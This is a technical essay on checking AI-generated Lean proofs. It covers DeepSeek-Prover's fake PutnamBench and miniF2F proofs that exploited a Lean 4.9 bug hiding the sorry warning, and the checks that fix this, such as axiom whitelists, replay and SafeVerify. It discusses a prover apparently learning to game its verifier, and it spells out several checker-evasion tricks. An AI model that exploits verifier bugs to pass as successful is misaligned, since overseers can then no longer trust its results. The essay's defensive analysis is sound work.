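Huajian Xin, the paper's first author, gave more detail in the forum discussion in May 2025, where he called the method "very straightforward" and said that it relied on warning messages. A proof containing `sorry` or `admit` would therefore have scored 0. Unlike a careless text search, this method would not reject a proof for having the word "sorry" in a comment, because Lean gives no warning there.

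A verifier that read only errors and warnings would still have accepted a proof that rested on a declared axiom. The fixed statement gave this model some protection, for the reason above. That protection came from the prompt, so it would disappear if someone used the same verifier with a model that wrote whole files.

The verifier's other weakness was that it could miss synthetic placeholders, because a program that reads Lean's messages can detect them only if Lean reports the accompanying error. Xin said he had not seen `apply?` in any proof that V1.5 generated. He thought DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used the same mechanism, and the missing message became a real problem with that model.

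A verifier error could have affected more than the reward. The researchers built part of the training data by expert iteration, so later versions of the model trained on whatever Lean had accepted. They also used Lean to score the benchmarks, where a theorem counts as solved if any of a fixed number of attempts passes, so one wrongly accepted attempt is enough. If the same check was used for the reward, the training data and the benchmarks, the benchmark scores would not have revealed its errors, because the same errors would have affected the scores.

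V1.5 could also search for proofs by combining whole proofs and single steps. When Lean reported an error, the program cut the text at the first error and had the model continue from there. A `sorry` causes no error and gives no place to cut, so this search also needed a separate test of whether a proof was complete.

### Leanabell-Prover and ignored warnings

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Kuaishou, further trained two open models, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and Goedel-Prover. Their paper, *Leanabell-Prover*, describes the reward in more detail than DeepSeek's paper does. A proof earned a success reward if Lean fully validated it and a penalty for critical errors such as type mismatches, infinite loops and unsolved goals. Lean also gave warnings, for instance about harmless redundant steps, and the researchers, worryingly, ignored warnings as long as compilation and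 verification succeeded.

This makes sense for redundant steps. Lean's style linters produce many such warnings, and a correct proof should not lose its reward over an unused variable. But Lean also reports `sorry` as a warning. Read literally, the rule would give the full reward to a proof consisting only of `sorry`, because it has no type mismatch, finishes at once, and leaves no unsolved goals.

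The description of the reward does not mention `sorry`, but "verification" could well have included a separate filter for it. Leanabell-Prover solved 59.8% of the problems in the test half of miniF2F, a standard benchmark of high-school competition mathematics, within 32 attempts each. This was 2.2 percentage points more than Goedel-Prover. If the model had learned to write `sorry`, its score should have been close to 100% under the literal rule, and would probably have fallen if the benchmark was stricter than the training. The modest gain is therefore some indirect evidence that the model was not relying on placeholders.

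That still does not show that a filter existed. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes writes, and both starting models had learned from finished proofs, so `sorry` may have been very rare in their output. But each training batch contained 1,024 proofs, 32 for each of 32 theorems, so even a model that wrote `sorry` in one proof out of 10,000 would do so about once every ten batches. Zhu argued similarly in the DeepSeek discussion that the model has to write `apply?` only once to be rewarded for it.

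### Separate flags in the Kimina Lean Server

The Kimina Lean Server made it harder to overlook the question. Marco Dos Santos, who used it for his own team's verification, posted the result for a proof from the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper on 1 May 2025. It had three fields:

```
has_error: False
is_valid_no_sorry: False
is_valid_with_sorry: True
```

The proof had compiled without an error but was valid only if placeholders were allowed. To check whether a newly translated statement is well formed, a researcher can put `sorry` after it and look at `is_valid_with_sorry`, but assigning rewards requires `is_valid_no_sorry`. A researcher who used either of the other two fields by mistake would reward every placeholder proof, though the field names make the mistake easy to notice.

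None of the three fields concerns declared axioms. The field names suggest that a proof that declared `False` as an axiom and used it would have no error and no `sorry`, and would count as valid in both senses. The axiom listing that Lean's reference manual recommends would have caught it.

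## DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing sorry warning, April to August 2025

DeepSeek announced DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 30 April 2025. It came in 7-billion and 671-billion-parameter versions, each of which could either write a proof straight away or reason in words first. The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam undergraduate mathematics competition written in Lean, with up to 1,024 attempts at each. The best earlier prover in the comparison by Ren and colleagues had solved 8.

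When the small model wrote proofs without reasoning first, it unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the large model had missed, which brought the total to 62. Many of its proofs used `Cardinal.toNat`, a Mathlib function that turns a finite cardinal (the size of a finite set) into a natural number. The large model's proofs did not use this function. Ren and colleagues described the finding under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" and printed two of the small model's proofs in an appendix.

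### Two proofs in the appendix

The next day, Wang Jingting wrote in the forum discussion of DeepSeek-Prover V2 that the small model worked very well on a local machine, but that both proofs in the appendix used `apply?` and seemed trivial apart from that step. If this search tactic finds a lemma that closes the goal outright, the step is valid. Otherwise, it prints suggestions for the user to paste into the proof and closes the goal with a placeholder.

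Jason Rute noticed that the proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. He asked whether the problem was misstated in PutnamBench or DeepSeek's checking program was faulty. Within about three hours of the first message, Pietro Monticone had run both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, and found them incomplete. The Kimina Lean Server had already flagged the first proof, probably because it ran a newer version of Lean.

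DeepSeek had not released its PutnamBench proofs, but it had published 439 proofs for miniF2F. Auguste Poiroux ran them all through Lean 4.9.0 and reported no problems. Five minutes later, Monticone pointed to an `apply?` in one of them. Poiroux knew what kind of fault he was looking for but missed it because his check, like DeepSeek's, relied on Lean to warn about `sorry`. Lean 4.9.0 gives no such warning for that file.

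Participants spent the rest of the day guessing at the cause. Compiling the file prints about 800 lines, mostly suggestions from `apply?`, and the editor VS Code stops underlining problems after 500 messages, so Thomas Zhu suspected that the suggestions had kept the warning from appearing. He dropped this idea after building a fake proof that hid its errors with only 23 suggestions. Participants also suspected `#print axioms`, but its problem turned out to be a separate bug in Lean 4.19, a much later version than DeepSeek's. On 3 May, Zhu posted a summary that distinguished the two bugs.

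### How Lean lost the error

In his own thread on the bug, Zhu had reduced DeepSeek's faulty proofs to a three-line example. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, then simplified it so that it no longer needed Mathlib:

```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0 prints some suggestions for this file but no error or warning.

The second line contributes nothing to the proof and is there because of universe levels. Lean sorts its types into levels so that no type can contain itself. `Nat` belongs to `Type 0`, `Type 0` belongs to `Type 1`, and so on. `Type _` leaves the level blank for Lean to work out. Nothing in this theorem determines the level, so Lean turns it into a parameter called `u_1`. A theorem can have such a parameter only if its statement mentions it or the user has declared it. The statement here is just `False`, so Lean should reject the theorem.

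According to Zhu's reading of the source code, Lean 4.12 and earlier versions do the following:

1. `apply?` finds no lemma that proves `False`. It prints its suggestions and fills the goal with a synthetic `sorry`, but does not log the error that should go with one.
2. No goals remain, so Lean checks the universe levels in the finished term. It finds `u_1` and raises an error.
3. The text of the error includes the faulty term, and the term includes the synthetic `sorry`. Lean discards error messages that contain one, because they normally repeat a problem that the user has already seen.
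4. The error still stops Lean's work on the theorem. Lean never reaches the step that sends the term to the kernel, adds the theorem to the environment and warns about `sorry`.
5. Lean goes on to the next command. The log contains no error, so the build reports success.

The trick needs both a synthetic placeholder, which `apply?` creates, and the stray universe level. Monticone tried `apply?` alone on `False` in Lean 4.9.0 and got the usual `sorry` warning, so Lean does warn about a synthetic placeholder when the theorem has no other error. With the stray universe level and an ordinary `sorry`, Lean shows the error about the level. Zhu confirmed the explanation by replacing `apply?` with a direct use of `sorryAx`. Lean reported nothing when the `sorryAx` flag was set to synthetic and showed the universe-level error when it was not.

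Lean still gave style warnings for DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof, for example about tactics it never ran. It did not show the two messages that mattered, the error about the universe level and the warning about `sorry`. Zhu's summary that `apply?` suppresses all later warnings and errors is therefore slightly too broad.

`Cardinal.toNat` brings in a stray universe level in a less obvious way. Mathlib has a separate type of cardinals for each level. The next example, adapted from one that Rute posted, shows the pattern in the small model's proofs:

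```
theorem all_equal (a b : Nat) : a = b := by
  calc
    a = Cardinal.toNat a := by simp
    _ = Cardinal.toNat b := by apply?
    _ = b := by simp
```

The statement to be proved is that any two natural numbers are equal. The proof uses `calc` to set out a chain of equations. The first and last steps are true because they only convert a number to a cardinal and back. The proof leaves the false middle step to `apply?`. Converting to cardinals has no mathematical benefit, because the middle step is as hard to prove as the original statement. But Lean cannot infer the universe level of the cardinals, so it creates the parameter that triggers the hidden error.

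By the time DeepSeek published, newer versions of Lean no longer behaved this way. Zhu traced the fix to a change in version 4.13 that moved the check of universe levels later. Since then, Lean has added the theorem to the environment with its placeholder and given the `sorry` warning. On 3 May, Zhu found a variant with a different hidden error that still worked in the then-current version. Morrison announced a fix for it two days later.

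### Which checks noticed

Zhu, Morrison and others ran the usual checks on these proofs in Lean 4.9.0:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Opening the file in VS Code | No errors or warnings |
| `lake build --wfail`, which compiles a project and fails on any warning | Success |
| lean4checker, which replays stored declarations through the kernel | Success |
| Using `f` in a later theorem | Error: unknown identifier |
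| `#print axioms` | Error: unknown constant |
| Rob Lewis's autograder | "Declaration not found in submission" |
| SafeVerify | Theorem "not found in submission" |

Replay is normally the strictest of these checks, but it passed because lean4checker only replays the declarations in a compiled file, and the false theorem was not among them. A second, independently written kernel would have accepted the file for the same reason.

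The checks that worked all looked up the theorem by name. Lewis's autograder, which he wrote to mark students' homework, checks that a submission contains the same theorems as the teacher's file. SafeVerify makes a similar comparison. On Lean 4.15, where the theorem does enter the environment, the autograder fails the same proof for a different reason, reporting "Proof contains sorry".

Rute (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that `#print axioms` would have exposed the problem by giving an error that the theorem did not exist, not by listing `sorryAx`. A script that ran the command and searched the output for `sorryAx` would have found nothing and could have accepted the proof. In the forum discussion, Rute proposed a stricter test, in which a proof passes only if Lean prints a list of axioms and the list contains no axioms other than the three standard ones.

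According to Rute's list, DeepSeek appeared to have used only the REPL, the interface that passes on Lean's messages. Ren and colleagues write that they tested their models in the same environment as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, whose verifier relied on warnings. Keeping an old environment is common because provers learn the names and conventions of one version of the library. When RexWang tried the released miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.19, 73 failed, mostly because Mathlib had renamed theorems. An upgrade would have removed the bug, but DeepSeek would have had to repair or regenerate many good proofs.

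People in the discussion disagreed about how serious the bug was. Rute at first described it as an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean. The mathematician Patrick Massot objected to the term "soundness bug", which he reserved for faults in the kernel. The kernel had never accepted these proofs, and in his view the main fault was that DeepSeek's pipeline did not check whether it had. Morrison called it a bad user-interface bug and thought any AI pipeline should confirm that the theorem it claims is in the environment, since anyone can write a few lines that redefine the word `theorem` to do nothing, and Lean will then accept a file full of false theorems. Zhu agreed that the kernel treats the two cases alike, but pointed out that his example contains only ordinary tactics and passes the automated tests that most projects use.

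Massot and Morrison were right about the logic, since nobody could have used the false theorem to prove anything else. That matters less for reinforcement learning, because a scoring program that reads only messages rewards such a proof as if it were real.

### How many proofs were affected

The 439 published miniF2F proofs cover 217 problems from the test half of the benchmark and 222 from the validation half. David Xu searched them for `apply?` and found it in one file, from the validation half. He then ran `#print axioms` on every theorem. The check failed on the theorem in that file and on `mathd_numbertheory_221`, whose proof needs nearly 18 GB of memory. GasStationManager, the forum user who maintains SafeVerify, adapted the tool to Lean 4.9.0 and got the same two failures. The proof of `mathd_numbertheory_221` passed on a larger machine. The headline miniF2F score of 88.9% covers only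 the test half, so it did not change.

The faulty proof is for the theorem that n nonnegative real numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. People usually prove this from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which the average of n nonnegative numbers is at least the n-th root of their product. The model wrote something like this inequality as an intermediate claim and put `apply?` in place of a proof.

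The claim itself was false as the model had written it. The model wrote the m-th root as the power `1 / m`, but m is a natural number, so Lean rounds 1/m down to 0 whenever m is greater than 1. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so the claim becomes that the average of any two or more nonnegative numbers is at least 1. When Xu compiled the file, one of the style warnings was that the assumption about the product was unused. The theorem is false without that assumption, because all the numbers could be 0, so a careful reader could have spotted the fake proof from this warning alone.

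The two appendix proofs were for Putnam problems from 2005 and 2007. Zhu compiled the 2005 proof in Lean 4.9.0 without an error or a warning. He could not compile the 2007 proof because its printed text has an indentation mistake, possibly from typesetting. Like the 2005 proof, it combines `Cardinal.toNat` with `apply?`, so the same explanation is likely.

Early reports made the problem sound larger than it was. In May, InfoQ (2025) carried a comment that the forum discussion suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense" and contained a hidden `sorry`. That fairly described the two proofs in the appendix, but they came from the small model and were not among the large model's 49. At first, nobody outside DeepSeek could check those 49. In a talk in Oxford on 6 May, Kevin Buzzard said that DeepSeek might well have broken the record but that this was still to be confirmed.

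On 3 June, George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, reported that he had run SafeVerify on the 49 proofs DeepSeek sent him and that all of them passed. He also compared the problems with their original wording and found that two of the Lean statements had small mistakes that made them much easier than intended. He sent DeepSeek corrected versions, and the count became 47 of 657. The count fell because of those mistakes, not because of `apply?`. Tsoukalas still called the result a new record by far. Other researchers adopted the corrected figure. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, for example, lists 47 solved problems for DeepSeek and 86 for its own best model.

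### The revised paper

Huajian Xin, who had left DeepSeek before the later work on V2, joined the forum discussion, but the company's other researchers did not. They responded in a revised version of the paper, which Rute noticed at the beginning of August. According to GasStationManager, who read it the same day, the revision acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. It adds that this behaviour is "noticeably absent" from the outputs of the 671B model. The April version had also used the phrase "noticeably absent" in a passage praising the 7B model's technique with cardinals.

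GasStationManager doubted the claim about the large model. DeepSeek had also replaced its collection of miniF2F proofs, and the file with `apply?` was gone. A table of the problems solved by the 671B model had changed to match, from all 18 problems in one algebra category of the validation half in April to 17 in the revision. If the table really lists the large model's results, that model produced at least one fake proof.

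The April version of the table makes this less certain. According to its caption, the researchers collected the validation results throughout training and then ran the 671B model on the problems that remained. That run added two problems, both from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The 220 solved earlier, including all 18 in the algebra category, make up 90.2% of the validation half. Elsewhere in the paper, Ren and colleagues report the same percentage as the success rate of the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 combined with a 7B prover. The fake proof could therefore have come from that 7B prover. The removal of the file shows that DeepSeek accepted the proof was bad, but it does not show which model wrote it.

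Either way, the caption suggests that DeepSeek's checks accepted the proof during training. The validation half of miniF2F was part of the training material, and expert iteration adds accepted proofs to the training data.

### Did training teach the trick?

On 1 May, Zhu thought the model had stumbled on a weakness. By the next morning he had worked out the role of `Cardinal.toNat`, which the small model had used "completely out of the blue", and he was starting to think that it had really discovered and exploited the bug. He suggested that DeepSeek's paragraph on skill discovery was still correct in a sense, if the skill was exploiting a bug.

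A good argument for this view is that neither `apply?` nor a detour through cardinals would have earned a reward alone if DeepSeek's checks rejected proofs with a `sorry` warning, as Xin believed. `apply?` produces that warning, and the detour achieves nothing by itself. Together they would have earned a full reward, so training could have strengthened the combination. Human authors have little reason to write it, since `apply?` does not belong in a finished proof, and Xin had not seen it in any proof by the previous model. The faulty miniF2F proof uses `Type*` to create the stray universe level, so DeepSeek's provers triggered the same bug in at least two ways.

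Fake proofs would also explain an odd result in the paper. On four of the five benchmarks, the small model did better when it reasoned first. On miniF2F, for instance, it solved 82.0% of the test problems with reasoning and 75.0% without. But on PutnamBench, it solved 11 problems with reasoning and 23 without, while the large model solved only 16 without reasoning.

On the first day, Rute raised the main objection by asking why the model did not use `apply?` more often if the tactic could solve everything. Leni Aniva answered that DeepSeek had probably not trained the model long enough for one trick to dominate. `apply?` is rare in the miniF2F files, but this is weak evidence by itself, because DeepSeek released only one proof for each solved problem and the model could find genuine proofs for most of them.

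The problems the models failed to solve are more informative. The small model, without reasoning, made 1,024 attempts at each of the 649 PutnamBench problems that worked in Lean 4.9.0 and solved 23. None of its roughly 640,000 attempts at the other problems produced a fake proof that passed the checks. The trick should work on nearly any theorem, so a model that had learned it as a general method would have "solved" almost the whole benchmark. At most, this model had learned a narrow habit that occasionally worked.

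Even that habit may owe less to training than it seems. Mathlib uses `Cardinal.toNat` to define the number of elements of a finite type, so a model working on a counting problem could have good reason to introduce the function, then get stuck and write `apply?`. With 1,024 attempts per problem, this would occasionally happen by chance. The checker would accept these false proofs and reject other failed attempts, so the pattern would recur among accepted proofs even if the model rarely produced it. Ren and colleagues write that the small model used `Cardinal.toNat` frequently, but don't say whether they counted rejected attempts.

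It is also unclear which stage of training would have been responsible. The pattern appeared when the small model wrote proofs without reasoning first. The model learned that mode from proofs collected by expert iteration, while the paper describes the later reinforcement learning mainly as improving the mode with reasoning. The heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" may therefore name the wrong stage. A fake proof could have influenced training in either stage.

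In a reply to Rute's list, GasStationManager argued that any model trained by reinforcement learning will use an exploit if it comes across one. That is a good reason to improve the checks, but it does not establish what happened in this case. Establishing that would require knowing how often `apply?` and `Cardinal.toNat` appeared together in all the model's attempts, accepted or not, and whether this became more common during training. DeepSeek has released the finished models but not the training logs that would show this. On the available evidence, training probably did reinforce the trick in the small model, but for the large one there is only a single proof of uncertain origin.

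## From warnings to axiom whitelists, since May 2025

DeepSeek's checking program accepted fake proofs because it relied on Lean's messages, and over the following days it became clear that there was no agreed alternative. Jason Rute wrote in *A better Lean checker* (2025) on 7 May that it was hard to know the right way to check Lean code from an untrusted author. He asked Lean's developers for an official tool.

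The Lean Language Reference now describes four checks, from least to most strict. The user looks for blue check marks in the editor (or a build without errors or warnings), lists the theorem's axioms, replays the compiled file with lean4checker, and compares the proof with a trusted statement using a tool called comparator. A text search of the submitted file takes less computation and does not need Lean.

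### Searching the source

A source scan rejects a submitted file if it contains a forbidden word, usually `sorry`, `admit` or `axiom`. The scan takes almost no compute and catches the obvious cases.

Scanning the submitted file for banned words can also give the wrong result. Unless the program strips comments first, it rejects a correct proof that contains the comment "no sorry needed here". It also accepts a proof that uses `apply?`, `stop` or any other tactic that can insert a placeholder under a different name. After the DeepSeek case, Auguste Poiroux planned to make LeanInteract detect such tactics and asked in the forum discussion of DeepSeek-Prover V2 which others he should include. No such list can be complete, because anyone can write a new Lean tactic. Banning `apply?` would also reject the proofs in which it works. A scan of the submitted file also cannot find a placeholder or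 an axiom in a file that it imports.

Scanning the source is still useful for some programming tasks. The *SafeVerify* documentation suggests searching for `implemented_by`, `extern` and `noncomputable`, which affect how or whether a program runs and are hard to detect in a compiled file.

### Reading the sorry warning

When Lean adds a declaration to the environment, it checks the declaration for `sorryAx` and logs a warning if it finds any. A program that reads this warning, as DeepSeek's did, is unaffected by comments, and Lean normally logs the warning no matter which tactic inserted the placeholder.

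A theorem that cites an unfinished lemma gets no warning of its own, so the program has to reject any file that produces a `sorry` warning. This check still misses declared axioms and any placeholder in an import that Lean compiled earlier. Kyle Miller said in *Alias for sorry* (Dvořák, 2022) that, as far as he knew, users could not make a new axiom cause a warning.

The warning can also go missing for a placeholder that someone typed. Eric Wieser reported such a case in October 2025, in *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*. With different names, his example is:

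```
set_option Elab.async false
theorem first_gap : False := by
  as_aux_lemma => sorry
theorem second_gap : False := by
  as_aux_lemma => sorry
```

The first line turns off asynchronous elaboration, in which Lean works on several proofs in parallel. The tactic `as_aux_lemma` moves part of a proof into an auxiliary theorem. Lean warned about both theorems when asynchronous elaboration was on, but only about `first_gap` when it was off.

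Wieser suspected that Lean was reusing an auxiliary theorem. Miller explained that Lean stores these theorems and looks them up by statement alone, regardless of their proofs. Both theorems need an auxiliary proof of `False`, so `second_gap` cites the one Lean made for `first_gap` and contains no placeholder itself.

A program that rejects a file for any `sorry` warning would have rejected this one, but a program that scores several theorems in one file by matching warnings to theorems would have accepted `second_gap`. A model's proof could run into the same problem without using `as_aux_lemma` explicitly, because `omega`, a common arithmetic tactic, creates auxiliary theorems by the same mechanism. Listing the axioms of `second_gap` should show `sorryAx`, since the proof cites an auxiliary theorem that depends on it.

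Whether a program accepts a placeholder also depends on how its tools classify it. Axiom Math (2026), which runs an online Lean-processing service, changed its `check` tool to report `sorry`, axioms and unsafe code as warnings instead of errors. Anyone who checks only for that tool's errors will now accept all three.

### Listing the axioms

`#print axioms` does not use the log. It searches the stored declarations in roughly these steps:

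1. Put the theorem's name on a list of names to visit.
2. Take a name from the list, skip it if it has come up before, and look it up in the environment.
3. If it belongs to an axiom, add it to the result.
4. Put every name that occurs in the declaration's type, and in its proof or definition if it has one, on the list.
5. Repeat until the list is empty.

In the earlier example, `main_result` proves 5 = 6 by citing `helper`, and `helper` ends in `sorry`. The search starts at `main_result`, finds `helper` in its proof, then `sorryAx` in the proof of `helper`. Lean prints that `main_result` depends on `sorryAx`. The result would be the same if `helper` were in another file or if a hundred theorems stood between the two.

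The search visits each declaration once and does not recheck proofs, so it cannot establish whether the kernel ever accepted those declarations. It also does not compare the theorem with the one the user asked for.

Rocq's `Print Assumptions` does the same job. It prints "Closed under the global context" for a theorem without axioms, and otherwise lists each assumption with its type. Every unfinished Lean proof leads to the same name, `sorryAx`, but Rocq's `Admitted` turns an unfinished theorem into an axiom under the theorem's own name. A program that checks Rocq proofs therefore has to reject every axiom outside a list of acceptable ones, rather than search the output for a single name.

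### The Lean 4.19 bug

While investigating DeepSeek's proofs, Thomas Zhu came across a theorem without a proof for which `#print axioms` listed no axioms. A version that David Xu tested, with different names, is:

```
universe u
theorem broken : False := by
  let same {α : Type u} : α → α := id
  sorry
#print axioms broken
```

In Lean 4.18, the last line correctly listed `sorryAx`, but in a release candidate of Lean 4.19 it printed that `broken` did not depend on any axioms.

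The cause was a side effect of asynchronous elaboration. Lean 4.19 kept a general environment alongside the kernel's, which holds only what the kernel has accepted, so that later commands could continue while Lean was still checking a proof. The proof of `broken` mentions a universe level `u` that its statement does not, so Lean raised an error and the theorem never reached the kernel's environment, but its name stayed in the general one.

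`#print axioms` found the name `broken` in the general environment, so it did not report an unknown constant. It then searched for axioms in the kernel's environment, which did not contain the theorem, and skipped the name without a message. Because the search found no axioms, Lean printed the same message as it does for a valid proof that uses no axioms.

A build check still caught the problem because Lean logged the error about the universe level, and a build with an error fails. The log also had the usual `sorry` warning. When Xu used the theorem to prove 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel reported an unknown constant.

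DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs in Lean 4.9 did the opposite, building successfully but giving an error under `#print axioms`. Zhu therefore suggested using both checks, but warned that a future exploit might get past both. A later change to Lean fixed the axiom search for theorems missing from the kernel's environment.

### Can users rely on #print axioms?

The bug led to an argument about what kind of tool `#print axioms` is. Patrick Massot called the fault "a bug in a convenience command". He thought making the command more reliable would be nice, but that the guarantee comes from the kernel, which had not accepted the theorem.

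Zhu replied that people expect the command to be correct rather than treating it as a flawed extra, and that claims about major formalization projects usually rely on it. Rute added that most Lean users never run an external checker. He also wanted the community to decide whether the command was part of Lean's trusted computing base, the set of programs that must be correct for a checked proof to be trustworthy.

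In Rute's thread, Zhu stated precisely what users should be able to trust. Suppose the command reports the axioms a₁, …, aₙ for a theorem with statement C, and the axioms have statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Then it should be possible to prove

```
A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ → C
```

without any axioms. In the 4.19 example, C was `False` and n was 0, so the output implied that `False` had a proof from no assumptions at all. Zhu also proposed a way to test each answer. A program could rebuild the proof with the listed axioms as explicit premises and send the result to the kernel.

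Mario Carneiro thought it was a bad idea to discourage people from using the search function behind the command. As far as he knew, the function was correct for any environment that the kernel could have built. Strange results came from malformed environments, and replaying the declarations first would remove those.

His answer deals with the bug but not with hostile files. Niels Voss pointed out in the same thread that Lean code can change the behaviour of `#print axioms`. A file could also print a line that looks like the command's output, and a program that reads only the log could not distinguish the two. When a model writes the whole file, Massot's description is therefore safer for a command that runs inside that file. A separate program can run the same search on a replayed environment and get a result that the file could not have altered.

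### Whitelists and blacklists

Once a program has the list of axioms a proof uses, it can reject the proof if any name is forbidden or accept it only if every name is permitted. In May 2025, RexWang suggested checking the list for `sorryAx`, in effect a blacklist with one entry, while Rute suggested permitting only the three standard axioms.

Blacklists work when the user knows which axiom to avoid. In *forbid_axioms*, Johan Commelin (2023) wanted a command that would stop the theorems in a file from depending on axioms he named. With Carneiro's help, he wrote one that reported every theorem depending on a named axiom. Carneiro had first suggested a linter that inspects each command as Lean processes it, but warned that it would miss declarations a program adds directly to the environment.

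A model can give a new axiom any name, so a blacklist cannot list every name in advance. Since version 4.29, Lean also adds a separately named axiom for each proof by native evaluation, such as `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`, an example from Joachim Breitner's *Heads up* (2026). In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits used a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code to "prove" the theorem in Lean 4.33.1. The editor showed blue check marks, but the axiom list had a fourth entry, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. A whitelist of the three standard axioms would have rejected this entry, which a blacklist of older names would have missed.

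A whitelist can catch a bad proof even when the search misses some of the axioms it depends on. *Axioms used by csimp are not reported* (Wieser, 2025) declares an axiom called `cheating` that asserts `False`, and uses it to justify an instruction that makes the compiler replace the number 1 with 2. It then proves 1 = 2 by running compiled code. The search did not list `cheating`, because the proof term never mentions it, but it did list `Lean.ofReduceBool`, the compiler axiom of that time. A whitelist that excluded `Lean.ofReduceBool` would therefore have rejected the proof, while a check for `sorryAx` or even for `cheating` would have accepted it.

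Xu worried that a model might redefine the three permitted axioms. Lean rejects a second declaration with the same full name, so a file that imports Lean's usual definitions cannot replace `propext` with something stronger. As a further check, a program can compare the axioms' types as well as their names.

Leni Aniva proposed putting the restriction into Lean as an option:

```
set_option forbid_new_axioms true
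```

Lean would then reject new axioms and `sorry` for the rest of the current scope. Aniva compared this to a setting in Rust that forbids unsafe code. Zhu liked the idea, but Carneiro objected that it would work only "until the tool learns how to use `set_option forbid_new_axioms false`". Xu had raised the same problem two days earlier.

The option would help people who want to avoid accidental axioms. When a model writes the whole file, Carneiro's objection seems decisive unless Lean also prevents the file from switching the option off. Even a locked option would not stop code that changes the environment directly, so the person running the check has to keep the list of permitted axioms in a separate program that the model cannot edit.

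### Choosing the permitted axioms

The three standard axioms are not the right whitelist for every task. When Riccardo Brasca wrote *Checking which axioms are used in a project* (2025), he was formalizing synthetic differential geometry, a theory that contradicts classical logic. His project had its own axiom, and he needed to make sure that nothing in it used `Classical.choice`, one of the three standard axioms.

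Some benchmark problems also declare axioms, and Rute gave the example of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. A fixed whitelist of three axioms would reject every proof that uses an axiom supplied with the problem, while a checker that permitted all declared axioms would let the model add its own. A checker should instead take the permitted axioms from the trusted problem file and accept them in the submission only if their names and types are unchanged. Users of SafeVerify can edit its list of allowed axioms for such problems.

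Whoever writes the problem must then make sure that its assumptions do not contradict each other. If they do, the model can prove anything without breaking the rule. The same can happen with ordinary hypotheses, and the proof's axiom list can still contain only permitted axioms. In the revised version of their paper, Ren and colleagues give an example of their model exploiting contradictory hypotheses in a CombiBench problem.

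### Axiom lists inside Lean modules

Lean's module system, a newer way of organizing files, creates a different difficulty because a module shows other modules only what its author exposes. The proofs of its theorems normally stay hidden, so changing a proof does not affect files that only use the theorem. This speeds up large projects.

`#print axioms` needs the proofs of imported theorems to find the axioms they use. In *theorem vs axiom elaborating difference* (Mayorov, 2026), Robin Arnez explained that an imported theorem looks like an axiom inside a module that has no access to its proof. Lean therefore gave an error when someone ran the command inside a module. Otherwise, it would have listed every imported theorem, `opaque` constant and hidden definition as an axiom.

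An earlier edition of The Lean Language Reference gave a workaround, which was to import the module into an ordinary file outside the module system and run the command there. The June 2026 edition, which links to the documentation for Lean 4.32, no longer mentions this restriction. That suggests the developers have removed it, but the workaround is still the safer choice for anyone using an older version.

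With a whitelist, this difficulty causes false rejections. Axiom Math had to correct its proof-verification tool, which had rejected a valid proof because it treated dependencies between modules as disallowed axioms. Ignoring unfamiliar names would be a dangerous fix because it would also let real axioms through.

### Replaying the compiled file

Lean stores the declarations of a compiled file in an `.olean` file. lean4checker reads these declarations and runs each one through the kernel again. With `--fresh`, it also replays the imports, which takes longer but does not rely on earlier checks of the libraries.

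Replay protects against declarations that entered the environment without a proper check. A file can contain code that adds a theorem directly, or it can set `debug.skipKernelTC`, an option that makes Lean skip the kernel. Bugs in parallel processing can have the same effect. In all these cases the log may be clean and the axiom list normal, but the kernel will reject an invalid proof during replay.

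Placeholders and axioms pass replay because a theorem that uses `sorryAx` has a correctly typed proof from an axiom. On 2 May 2025, in *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, Wieser asked for an option to forbid all axioms except the standard ones. GasStationManager replied that SafeVerify already did this. Replay also can't show that the expected theorem is present. Carneiro noted in Rute's thread that a correctly formed `.olean` file could be empty.

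Rocq's separate checker, `coqchk`, has the same limitation. It rechecks compiled files, but a user reported in the Coq forum thread *Safe mode checking nothing was admitted?* that it accepted admitted proofs. One reply suggested running it with `--output-context`, which prints a summary of the checked files, and searching the output for the line "Axioms: <none>". Its author wasn't sure that this would keep working in future versions, and another participant proposed an option that would make `coqchk` fail if it found an axiom. The summary covers the whole context, so a harmless axiom in an imported library can also make this test fail. `Print Assumptions` lists only the assumptions that a particular theorem uses.

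### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

Redefining notation, as in the earlier `Real.sqrt` example, is one way to change what a theorem means. Rute gave a simpler one, shown here with different names:

```
local instance wrongAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem odd_sum : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line makes Lean interpret `+` on natural numbers as multiplication. The theorem then means that 1 times 0 is 0, and `rfl` proves it. Rute reported that the file passes `lake build`, lean4checker and `#print axioms`, and that Lean still displays the statement as 1 + 0 = 0.

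SafeVerify detects this by comparing two compiled files. The target file contains the required theorems and definitions, with `sorry` wherever the model must supply something, and the submission contains the model's work. SafeVerify replays both files through the kernel, then checks that each declaration in the target has a match in the submission with the same name, kind and type. In the example, the stored types differ because one refers to ordinary addition and the other to `wrongAdd`. Finally, SafeVerify collects the axioms of every theorem and definition in the submission and compares them with the whitelist.

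SafeVerify also compares declaration kinds, so it would reject the earlier `opaque sortList` if the target declared `sortList` as a `def`. It would still accept an equally useless `def` if the target contained no theorem about sorting.

Complete definitions in the target must keep their bodies, but definitions that depend on `sorry` may change. This exception can go further than the problem's author intended:

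```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry
def quadruple (n : Nat) : Nat := double (double n)
theorem quadruple_eq (n : Nat) :
    quadruple n = 4 * n := sorry
```

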